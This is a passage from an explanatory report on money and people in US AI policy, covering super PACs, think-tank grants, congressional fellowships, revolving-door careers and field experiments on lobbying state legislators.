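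Election spending is separate from research grants and far larger. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The biggest one in AI, Leading the Future, has received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. That gift is 40 times the cash in OpenAI's grant round. Totals that combine election spending with research grants therefore exaggerate how much goes to research.

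### How funding could change the work

Grants differ in how much they restrict a think tank. General support pays for the whole organisation and lets its leaders choose what to study. A project grant pays for an agreed piece of work, so the funder has usually approved the question before the work starts.

General support may protect a think tank's independence better than project grants do, but much depends on its size. For a think tank that spends $5 million a year, an average OpenAI grant would be about 1.4% of the budget, and the think tank could manage without another. If one foundation supplied half of its income, losing that foundation would mean dismissing staff. Project grants therefore probably affect which questions a think tank takes up, while a dominant general supporter probably affects what the whole organisation is willing to argue.

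Neither kind of influence requires anyone to alter a report. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. Those researchers publish more and rise to senior posts, where they help choose the next generation. Even if all of them are honest, the field moves towards the company's position. Philanthropies can have the same effect, since a foundation worried about catastrophe will naturally hire and fund people who share the worry. Some funders also pay the salaries of policy fellows in government offices.

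Funders can also draw attention to a real problem that is convenient for them. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, but when Coca-Cola paid for research on it, the company took some attention away from sugar. OpenAI's grants carry a milder version of this risk. Studies of tax and retraining are useful, but they leave a small think tank less time to ask whether a company should release a particular model. Leach's complaint about talk of AI's future benefits could also apply to safety funders, if research on extinction crowds out research on discrimination or scams.

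Dropped conclusions are the hardest effect to observe, because nobody publishes them. Leaks from companies show how this can happen. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. A think tank is less likely to produce documents like these, because a director can quietly decline to start a project that a donor would dislike.

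### Measured funding effects

The best evidence of a funding effect comes from medicine and public health, where researchers compare the conclusions of published work on the same question according to who paid for it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collect several such findings. Studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely report better treatment results than other studies do. Scientists with tobacco money were less likely to find that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer, and reviewers with soft-drink money were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity.

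This method can't distinguish a funder who changes people's minds from one who chooses people who already agree. The difference matters a great deal for judging an individual researcher's honesty, but less to a legislator, who sees a slanted body of evidence either way.

Research involving Meta shows how a choice of method can alter a conclusion. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and many statisticians treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Meta's research on the benefits of Facebook for well-being used a looser cut-off of 0.1. In a collaboration between Meta and outside academics on the 2020 election, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The researchers had tested many outcomes, so they adjusted for the chance that some would look significant by luck. This raised the p-value to 0.076, and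 they reported no significant effect. Under the cut-off that Meta used for benefits, the adjusted result would still have been significant. The adjustment was good practice, but the complaint is that Meta's researchers applied a stricter standard to possible harm than to possible benefit.

These findings can't be used to estimate how much funding affects the positions of AI think tanks. A clinical trial tests whether a drug works, and other trials can check the result, but a recommendation to speed up permits for data centres depends on values as well as evidence. A fairer test would follow think tanks that start to receive money from an AI company and compare changes in their positions with changes at similar think tanks that don't. Even then, a think tank might have sought the grant because its views were already changing.

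### Accusations against safety groups

The charge that safety campaigners serve Anthropic began as a charge against the company itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit an industry or a company. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner extended the charge to other organisations, reporting that allies of the company back groups that warn about AI's possible harms (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

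*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, goes further. It alleges that organisations with shared funders planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. It cites, for example, an open letter signed by 1,300 employees of AI companies, which two non-profits linked to effective altruism helped to organise. An opinion article, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), argues that Anthropic has a commercial motive, because it sells access to closed models and would gain from rules that held back rivals whose models anyone can download.

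A shared funder is weak evidence that anyone gave instructions, although the financial ties are real and the motive is plausible. Even amuse on X accepts that no document shows Tallinn directing the groups he funds. A simpler explanation is that people who feared an AI catastrophe funded both a company that promised to be careful and non-profits that campaigned for caution.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to check whether the non-profits oppose Anthropic when doing so could hurt the company. The Center for AI Safety did so on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It published a statement, "MisAnthropic", accusing the company of abandoning its safety commitments, and also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. An organisation working for Anthropic's shareholders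 would be very unlikely to have done this that week. This is strong evidence that the Center, which Coefficient Giving has funded, doesn't work for them, but it doesn't show the same for every other group.

Coefficient Giving had answered similar criticism in December 2025, when its communications director told Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that the organization sees enormous potential in AI for science and economic growth as well as unprecedented risks. That is close to a dual mandate to promote AI and limit its risks, although the risks have received most of the attention.

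### Accusations against industry groups

Critics of the industry object more to hidden money than to shared beliefs. Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) affiliated with Leading the Future, campaigns on AI policy and does not have to name its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, texted a journalist that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

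Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been counting Brockman's personal gift to the super PAC as OpenAI's money, but outsiders cannot check this without a public list of donors.

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, or faking support from ordinary people. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X that posed as independent users.

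The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that more than 80 social media personalities had apparently taken money to promote the technology industry's interests, according to TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. Several posts supported sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia stood to gain from those sales, but that alone doesn't establish who paid for the posts.

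Critics of safety groups have mostly relied on published grants and known investments, and the argument is about what the money was for. With Build American AI, the source of the money is itself in dispute. However, one safety group, the AI Policy Institute, also began with anonymous donors.

### Fear of Nvidia

A company can also affect research it does not fund. *Foundation for American Innovation*, in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as reporting "widespread fear" among think tank staff who publish work against Nvidia's interests, such as research that supports export controls. People told him of rumours that Nvidia had tried to get critics fired and had encouraged hostile press coverage, but he acknowledged that he had found no conclusive evidence. Adler also has a side in the wider debate, as a leader of Guidelight AI Standards, one of the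 two non-profits that helped with the employees' open letter.

Later reporting makes the fear easier to understand, though it doesn't prove the rumours. Former officials told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had tried to intimidate government staff (*Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, December 2026). One described a meeting in which Teter called an official "un-American" for asking about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips. A former official of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, said that Nvidia would not let the group even acknowledge the government's national security concerns. Nvidia replied that Teter is forthright and engages in respectful debate. The company's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists rose from four to 34.

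These accounts concern officials and a trade group that is supposed to speak for its members, but other companies may have been nervous too. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*, said that large technology firms had kept quiet for months because they feared losing access to Nvidia's chips, before Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business publicly supported export legislation.

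Some think tank researchers have spoken out. David Cowan, a fellow at FAI, publicly called Nvidia a national security risk, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the trade group's position under his own name in the CBS News report. These cases don't show how many others decided against speaking out. The fear seems credible, but widespread retaliation against think tanks remains unproven.

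### Disclosure, firewalls and caps

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and it often comes late. In 2025 NBC News published a story about legal threats that OpenAI had made against non-profits critical of it. OpenAI complained that the reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a note disclosing this. The facts in the story stood, but readers could now take the connection into account. Other interests may not appear in a list of donors. Coxe's connection to Nvidia comes through her husband's investments and her seat on Searchlight's board, so a think tank would have to publish its directors' major holdings to reveal a similar connection.

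A firewall is a rule that keeps funders out of editorial decisions. Tarbell says it never directs its fellows' coverage, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the work. Some of the fellows' reporting has been critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which suggests that the rule works. But the rule does not cover the choice of fellows, which is where Bak-Coleman and colleagues would look for bias.

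Some think tanks leave all positions to individual authors. In his Senate subcommittee testimony on chips and China, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen 2025), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that his institution takes no policy positions and that the views were his own. FAI generally works the same way. Colleagues at these think tanks can contradict each other in public, and a donor has no official position to buy, though the donor can still choose whose work to fund.

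A funding cap limits the share of a think tank's budget that may come from any one donor, for example to 10%, so that the think tank could survive losing any of them. Such a rule would prevent dependence on a single foundation but might not prevent dependence on several donors with similar interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn would count as two sources, although they invested in the same AI company in the same year. A strict cap would also make it hard to start a new organization. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, would have violated it at first because its initial funding came from one man.

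## How people move between think tanks, government and AI companies

A policy fellow works for a limited time in a government office or think tank, often paid by an outside organization. A donor could therefore pay for people inside government even if its share of any think tank's budget were capped. Congress wants fellows because it has few AI specialists of its own. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that no House member seemed to employ anyone to work only on AI until Moran, a Texas Republican, began recruiting a fellow in October 2026.

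### How a fellowship placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the AI fellowship that has drawn the most scrutiny. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, used to recruit staff for CSET, the Georgetown think tank. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that technical candidates were risky to hire because they knew nothing about policy, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI. He started the fellowship to give technical people a way into policy work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, incubated it and paid almost $3 million for the first group in 2022.

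Horizon's call for 2027 fellows, in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), describes a process that takes about a year. Candidates answer written questions, are interviewed, supply references and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology such as AI or biotechnology well but don't need policy experience. From January to March, those selected train part-time online while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos, and finish with a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.

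Matching takes place in April and May. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. The offices decide whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon says it doesn't direct anyone to a particular office, though its introductions presumably affect where fellows look first. Fellows start work around the summer. The host office supervises them and sets their tasks, and Horizon pays them.

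| Level | Usual experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under three years of full-time work and no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months, in think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least three years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years, with leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Each fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. In 2023, most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. That year, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want salaries high enough to attract people who would never accept government pay afterwards. The 2027 base salary is 24% higher, and the new senior level pays far more, so the risk of attracting such people has probably grown.

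Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows, and says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Those jobs include think tank posts and might include posts on the policy teams of AI companies, so the figure doesn't measure how many stayed in public service. TechCongress, an older non-profit that has put 140 technologists into congressional offices, uses a different measure. Its founder told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that two-thirds of its graduates had gone into public service or non-profits.

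Some fellows return to the think tank they came from. Lars Erik Schonander was briefing congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) when he decided that it "felt odd" to recommend policy without having worked in Congress. TechCongress paid for his year with the Senate Small Business Committee, where he helped to write proposals for renewing a research programme for small businesses. He has since published an essay on that programme, and FAI lists the essay among its work. FAI gained someone who understood the programme from working on it in Congress, and the committee had a year of help from someone whose usual employer has views on technology policy.

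Horizon's placements lean slightly towards Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken its fellows. Other fellows went to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments, and think tanks as different as RAND and the Heritage Foundation.

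### The 1970 act and the ethics rules

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The borrowed person usually stays employed by the home institution, which continues to pay their salary and benefits. The agency and the institution agree on whether the government will repay all, part or none of the cost.

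Staff on loan to the government must obey the main federal conflict-of-interest laws, which bar them from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of their home institution. These laws don't bar them from matters that affect only the institution's donors, who are the ones critics of AI fellowships worry about.

The Washington Examiner and Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) both state that the act also allows non-profits to pay fellows on Capitol Hill. However, the act's definition of a federal agency covers executive agencies and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, and does not mention the offices of individual members of Congress. Each chamber's own rules seem to govern fellowships in those offices. The Senate requires full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to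 its code of conduct. Under House guidance, a fellow's duties should bring the sponsor no benefit beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. That rule would bar Horizon's fellows from most work on AI, because the fellowship's first funder has a well-known interest in catastrophic risk. Horizon instead tries to address the problem by refusing money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. A donor who wants more people in government to understand AI would pass that test, whatever the donor expected those people to conclude.

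Companies fund some fellowships directly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, recruited a group of AI fellows in 2023 with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Those companies would have to obey the laws that the fellows' offices were considering, so Stretton's objection applies to the AAAS programme at least as strongly as to Horizon. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both defended themselves by citing AAAS as a precedent for paying congressional fellows with outside money, though its corporate funding makes it a poor precedent for independence from the industry.

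Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if the fellows stay in government. But in comments to Transformer, he questioned why Congress relies on the technology industry for "brain power" when it could hire the people itself.

### Courses for people already in government

FAI mostly trains people who already have policy jobs. Its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship lasts eight weeks and typically takes two to four hours a week. The summer 2026 round had 20 fellows, who met over Friday lunches and Tuesday dinners, went on a weekend retreat, and each wrote a two-page memo or did an equivalent project. FAI covers the meals and the retreat and offers a $1,500 stipend, which government employees must clear with their ethics offices.

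This is much less than a Horizon salary, and participants stay with their employers. But the course reaches people with more authority. Of the 38 past fellows in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, 15 work in Congress. Three work for the Senate Commerce Committee, one as its general counsel. Another alumnus leads the Bull Moose Project, which attacked the donors behind AI safety groups in a report, so the course evidently attracts people with strong views.

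The Foundation for American Innovation has since renamed the course, and its *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* gives a fair idea of what participants hear. The subjects include energy, chips, competition with China, jobs and national security. The word "safety" appears only in a session on children and the family, though the national security session may well cover catastrophic misuse. The speakers include Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and Tim Fist of IFP. A congressional aide who took the course would learn about AI mainly from people who want America to build it quickly.

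The AI Policy Leadership Network, which FAI runs with CNAS and Horizon, is for more senior people. Its first group of almost 40 came from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks and industry. They travelled to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development, with private dinners in Washington to follow. Like the Austin trip organised by the ITI Institute, the trade association's offshoot, this trip gave officials several days with the companies they may have to regulate. Officials in San Francisco would hear a good deal of the companies' side, even though the think tanks do not speak for those companies.

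Some of these programmes also recruit for one another. Horizon and FAI hold a joint workshop, and Harvard University's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) reports that many participants later joined FAI's course or one of Horizon's programmes. Horizon's Career Accelerator offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 per participant, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). FAI also hosts Horizon fellows. Someone new to the field could therefore get a first workshop, a grant, a salary and a job from two closely linked organisations. This is efficient for the recruit, but it gives a few people there a lot of say over who enters AI policy.

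### Dean Ball: from FAI to the White House to OpenAI

Dean Ball held research posts at the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025. He became the main author of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for AI, which the president announced on 23 July. On 11 August, less than four months after he joined, Ball said he was leaving. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* described the move as a return to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which had sent the government its own proposals for the plan in March.

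At FAI he wrote a draft statute on frontier AI and commented widely in the press. He also helped lead an open letter, signed by the chief executives of major AI companies, that called on Congress to require companies that make custom DNA to screen what they sell. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to run a new team on frontier AI policy. The team covers catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, jobs, and the company's relations with government, and its work includes proposals for legislation. He remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI.

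Ball gave his reasons for joining OpenAI in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expects AI companies themselves to make some of the most important decisions about how to govern AI, and he felt he could not develop his ideas further from outside one. OpenAI agreed to let him publish his newsletter, posts on X and forthcoming book without its approval or edits, although he may have to keep quiet about lawsuits and confidential plans. He does not expect to disagree starkly with the company. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay published on OpenAI's website in November, again states that the views are his own.

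The agreement protects his right to disagree, but he now works for a company that the laws he writes about would regulate. A reader who knows him only as an FAI fellow would be unaware of this. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that follows such moves, included him in a series of hostile profiles in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

Dean Ball's time in the White House does not seem to have won OpenAI much goodwill there. Within two weeks of his joining the company, a senior Trump administration official and a key adviser publicly attacked his views on regulation, after he predicted that the government would create legal risk for users of Chinese models. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggested that the quarrel could complicate the company's relations with the administration. Companies may still value former officials whom the current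 administration dislikes, because they know how a government makes decisions.

### Jason Matheny: from CSET to the White House to RAND

Jason Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $42 million in 2021. He held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became chief executive of RAND. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million to spend at his discretion on AI and biosecurity work. He also sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, and left that December. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND had reviewed the trust seat for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company.

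While in the White House, Matheny used the 1970 act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague, to help write AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement, using records the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore covered his salary, unlike a Horizon fellow's, even though Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's budget.

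Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained in 2024 that fellows like Buchanan could be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule, that he had worked throughout his career for American leadership in safe AI, and that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Biden and Trump had both used the same act to hire AI experts.

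The records show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but they contain no instruction from a donor. He says he held these views throughout his career. If so, the money may have mattered earlier, by helping a think tank that shared them grow large enough to supply White House staff.

### RAND and Biden's 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and share safety test results. Earlier that month, the Washington Examiner reported, Matheny had told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that he expected from the White House the following week.

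"Informed" could mean anything from giving a single briefing to supplying the wording of a clause. Matheny was speaking to his own staff and had some reason to make their work sound important. He had also recommended to the House Science Committee that Congress require licences for advanced AI, but the order required only reports. This is weak evidence against RAND's influence, though, because a president probably could not have created a licensing system without a new law. Comparing RAND's papers with successive drafts of the order would show much more about its influence.

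The evidence of what RAND staff did in Congress is clearer. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday told Politico that the document was not yet final. He also said that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations, and that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

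Congressional staff often ask for early drafts, and sending them one is not improper. But other experts could not criticise a plan they had never seen, and members of Congress might not have known where their aides' ideas came from.

### The case against privately paid experts, and the case for them

The critics' most basic complaint is that private donors choose people who then advise the public's representatives. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that casts some doubt on this reply. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests later disappeared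 from the description on Horizon's website. It dates from when Open Philanthropy was still incubating the programme, so it is better evidence about the first fellows than about those of 2027. Some fellows have since published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

Other critics care more about which subjects the fellows bring with them than about who the fellows are. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and weak privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would have time for only one attempt at an AI law. RAND's Hiday answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. Venkatasubramanian's point is the stronger one for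 Congress, because an aide who covers a dozen subjects may not be able to do both, even though analysts can. Not all of Horizon's fellows worked on catastrophic risks, however. Zwetsloot's examples included one who studied how to audit AI tools for fairness and another who helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

Raji also raised the common objection that licensing advanced AI, which several experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported, would protect large developers from smaller rivals. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, gave the usual answer that rules for frontier models would spare start-ups. This disagreement would exist even if nobody funded fellows.

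The main defence of fellowships is that offices without fellows would get their technical advice mostly from companies. Zwetsloot would prefer permanent government experts, partly so that officials are not "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and has said that fellowships are too small to fill the gap. Offices also say that they stay in charge. A spokesman for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senator decides policy and senior aides always supervise the fellow. This is surely true formally, but a supervisor who took on a fellow to supply missing expertise may not notice what a draft leaves out.

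David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Congressional offices have not always answered questions about their fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI, and his office would not say whether the fellow was working on his plan for AI licences. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. Banks may already have wanted such a law and taken the fellow for that reason.

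Separating these possibilities would require comparing offices that took a fellow with similar offices that did not. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices must have wanted a particular fellow who chose another host, and these could serve as the comparison group. A researcher could count the bills, letters and hearing questions from both groups before and after the placement, and sort them into catastrophic risks, present harms and other AI subjects. If offices with fellows did more on catastrophic risks and less on present harms than the others, Raji's fear would be justified. If they did more on both, Zwetsloot's account would be more plausible.

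The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows choose the offices they like best and 15 congressional offices is a small sample. Interviews could help with individual cases, and so could early drafts of bills that show which changes came from a fellow. Testing the charge of biased selection would require checking whether applicants who worry about catastrophe are selected more often than equally qualified applicants who don't. Horizon has the applications and could let an outside researcher study them without publishing any names.

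## What experiments show about persuading legislators

Fellows and congressional offices choose each other, so anyone who compares offices with and without a fellow has to guess how much they differed beforehand. In a field experiment, researchers decide at random which legislators to contact. With enough legislators, the contacted and uncontacted groups should otherwise be alike. Political scientists have run several such experiments on American legislators, mostly at the state level, and one was about AI.

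### An AI think tank's emails

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Each email contained a message about AI policy and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators that December.

Each email combined one of three kinds of content with one of two themes, making six versions. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. The theme was either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects. Schiff and Schiff describe one story about growing competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because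 of facial recognition.

The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which the researchers treat as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to either of the others.

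The theme made no difference, whichever party the legislator belonged to. In 2021, a think tank that both promotes AI and warns about it could therefore start with either message and hold the attention of both parties.

Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have long sessions and many full-time staff, and the better-resourced ones did engage much more. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law also engaged more. A think tank can therefore expect the most interest from well-staffed offices that are new to the subject, but offices with the least in-house advice are the hardest to reach.

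The experiment measured clicks and did not track whether anyone later supported a bill. An aide may click out of curiosity or to find out what the other side is arguing. A message that attracts attention can even reduce support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. The two parties' equal interest in the experiment may also not extend to other subjects. In Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, researchers emailed state legislators about childhood adversity, and local economic figures made Democrats, but not Republicans, more likely to open the message.

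### Lobbyists and a legislative staffer

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, measured whether legislators publicly backed a bill, which is closer to a vote. In four experiments between 2016 and 2018, three lobbyists gave technical information about real proposals to randomly chosen legislators in two states.

The first experiment took place in a Southern legislature with few staff. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met legislators in their offices and briefed each on four bills, drawn at random from a list of 16. A staffer for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The researchers then recorded who cosponsored the bills.

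The other three experiments took place in a Northern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. A private college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association for colleges, sent legislators information about state funding for higher education and asked them to tweet their support.

| Experiment | Who gave the information | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect, in percentage points (standard error) |
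|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Veterans' advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 1 | Caucus staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| 2 | College lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| 4 | Trade association president, by email | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The standard error shows how much an estimate could vary by chance, and the true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Tweets were rare, so the difference in the second experiment is between six legislators who tweeted in one group and three in the other. The results make a large gain from lobbying unlikely, but the experiments could have missed a gain of a point or two.

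At least some offices had read the emails. Several replied with a form letter that thanked the lobbyist for sharing his views and praised education in general but took no position on the funding.

The raw difference for the staffer is 10.4 points (26.7% minus 16.3%), an increase of more than 60%. This may overstate the staffer's effect, because some of the 16 bills were much more popular than others, and by chance the staffer's briefings included two of the popular ones unusually often.

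An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that briefings have no effect, that 40% of legislators cosponsor a popular bill, and that 10% cosponsor any other. If popular bills make up a fifth of the control group's cases and two-fifths of the staffer's, average support is 16% in the control group and 22% in the staffer's group. The staffer's briefings would appear to raise support by six percentage points, even though the difference is due to luck.

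To remove this distortion, Camp and colleagues compared legislators who had heard about a bill with legislators who had not heard about it. The estimated effect fell to 4 points, still an increase of about a quarter. With a standard error of 3.1, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. This experiment alone therefore does not establish that the staffer persuaded anyone.

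An earlier experiment in the same legislature makes it more likely that briefings have a real effect. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer, one of the three researchers, describes briefing about 75 legislators himself on behalf of a caucus, again on four bills out of 16. The briefings raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, from nearly 10%, and worked best with legislators who were already sympathetic. In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer found that information influenced legislators most on bills they were ideologically inclined to support, and that they took many of their positions from close colleagues. A think tank's briefing is therefore more likely to turn a sympathiser into a cosponsor than to convert an opponent, and its effect may depend on whom that sympathiser talks to.

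Camp and colleagues think that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates. This is plausible but unproven. The gap between the staffer and the advocate was only about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4 by a rough calculation. The staffer was also not neutral in every sense, since he worked for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs and all 16 bills were meant to benefit veterans. Legislators may have trusted him because he worked in the legislature. If so, a think tank gains more from having a former colleague in a legislator's office, as the fellowships provide, than from calling itself independent, though nobody has tested fellows in this way.

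The experiments provide little evidence about drafting, which is what many think tanks do best, because the lobbyists arrived when the bills were mostly finished. The researchers accept that expertise may matter more when legislators are deciding what to put in a bill. The setting may also matter. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying legislators' aides raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyists took the aides to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol. That result suggests that the dinners and retreats that think tanks and trade groups hold for congressional aides matter more than the briefing papers.

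### Offering research without asking for support

Other researchers have tried giving legislators evidence without asking them to back anything. In the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, trained go-betweens ask a legislator's office what it is already working on, then find academics who know the subject. The academics, who promise not to lobby, may write a short brief, speak at an event or comment on draft language.

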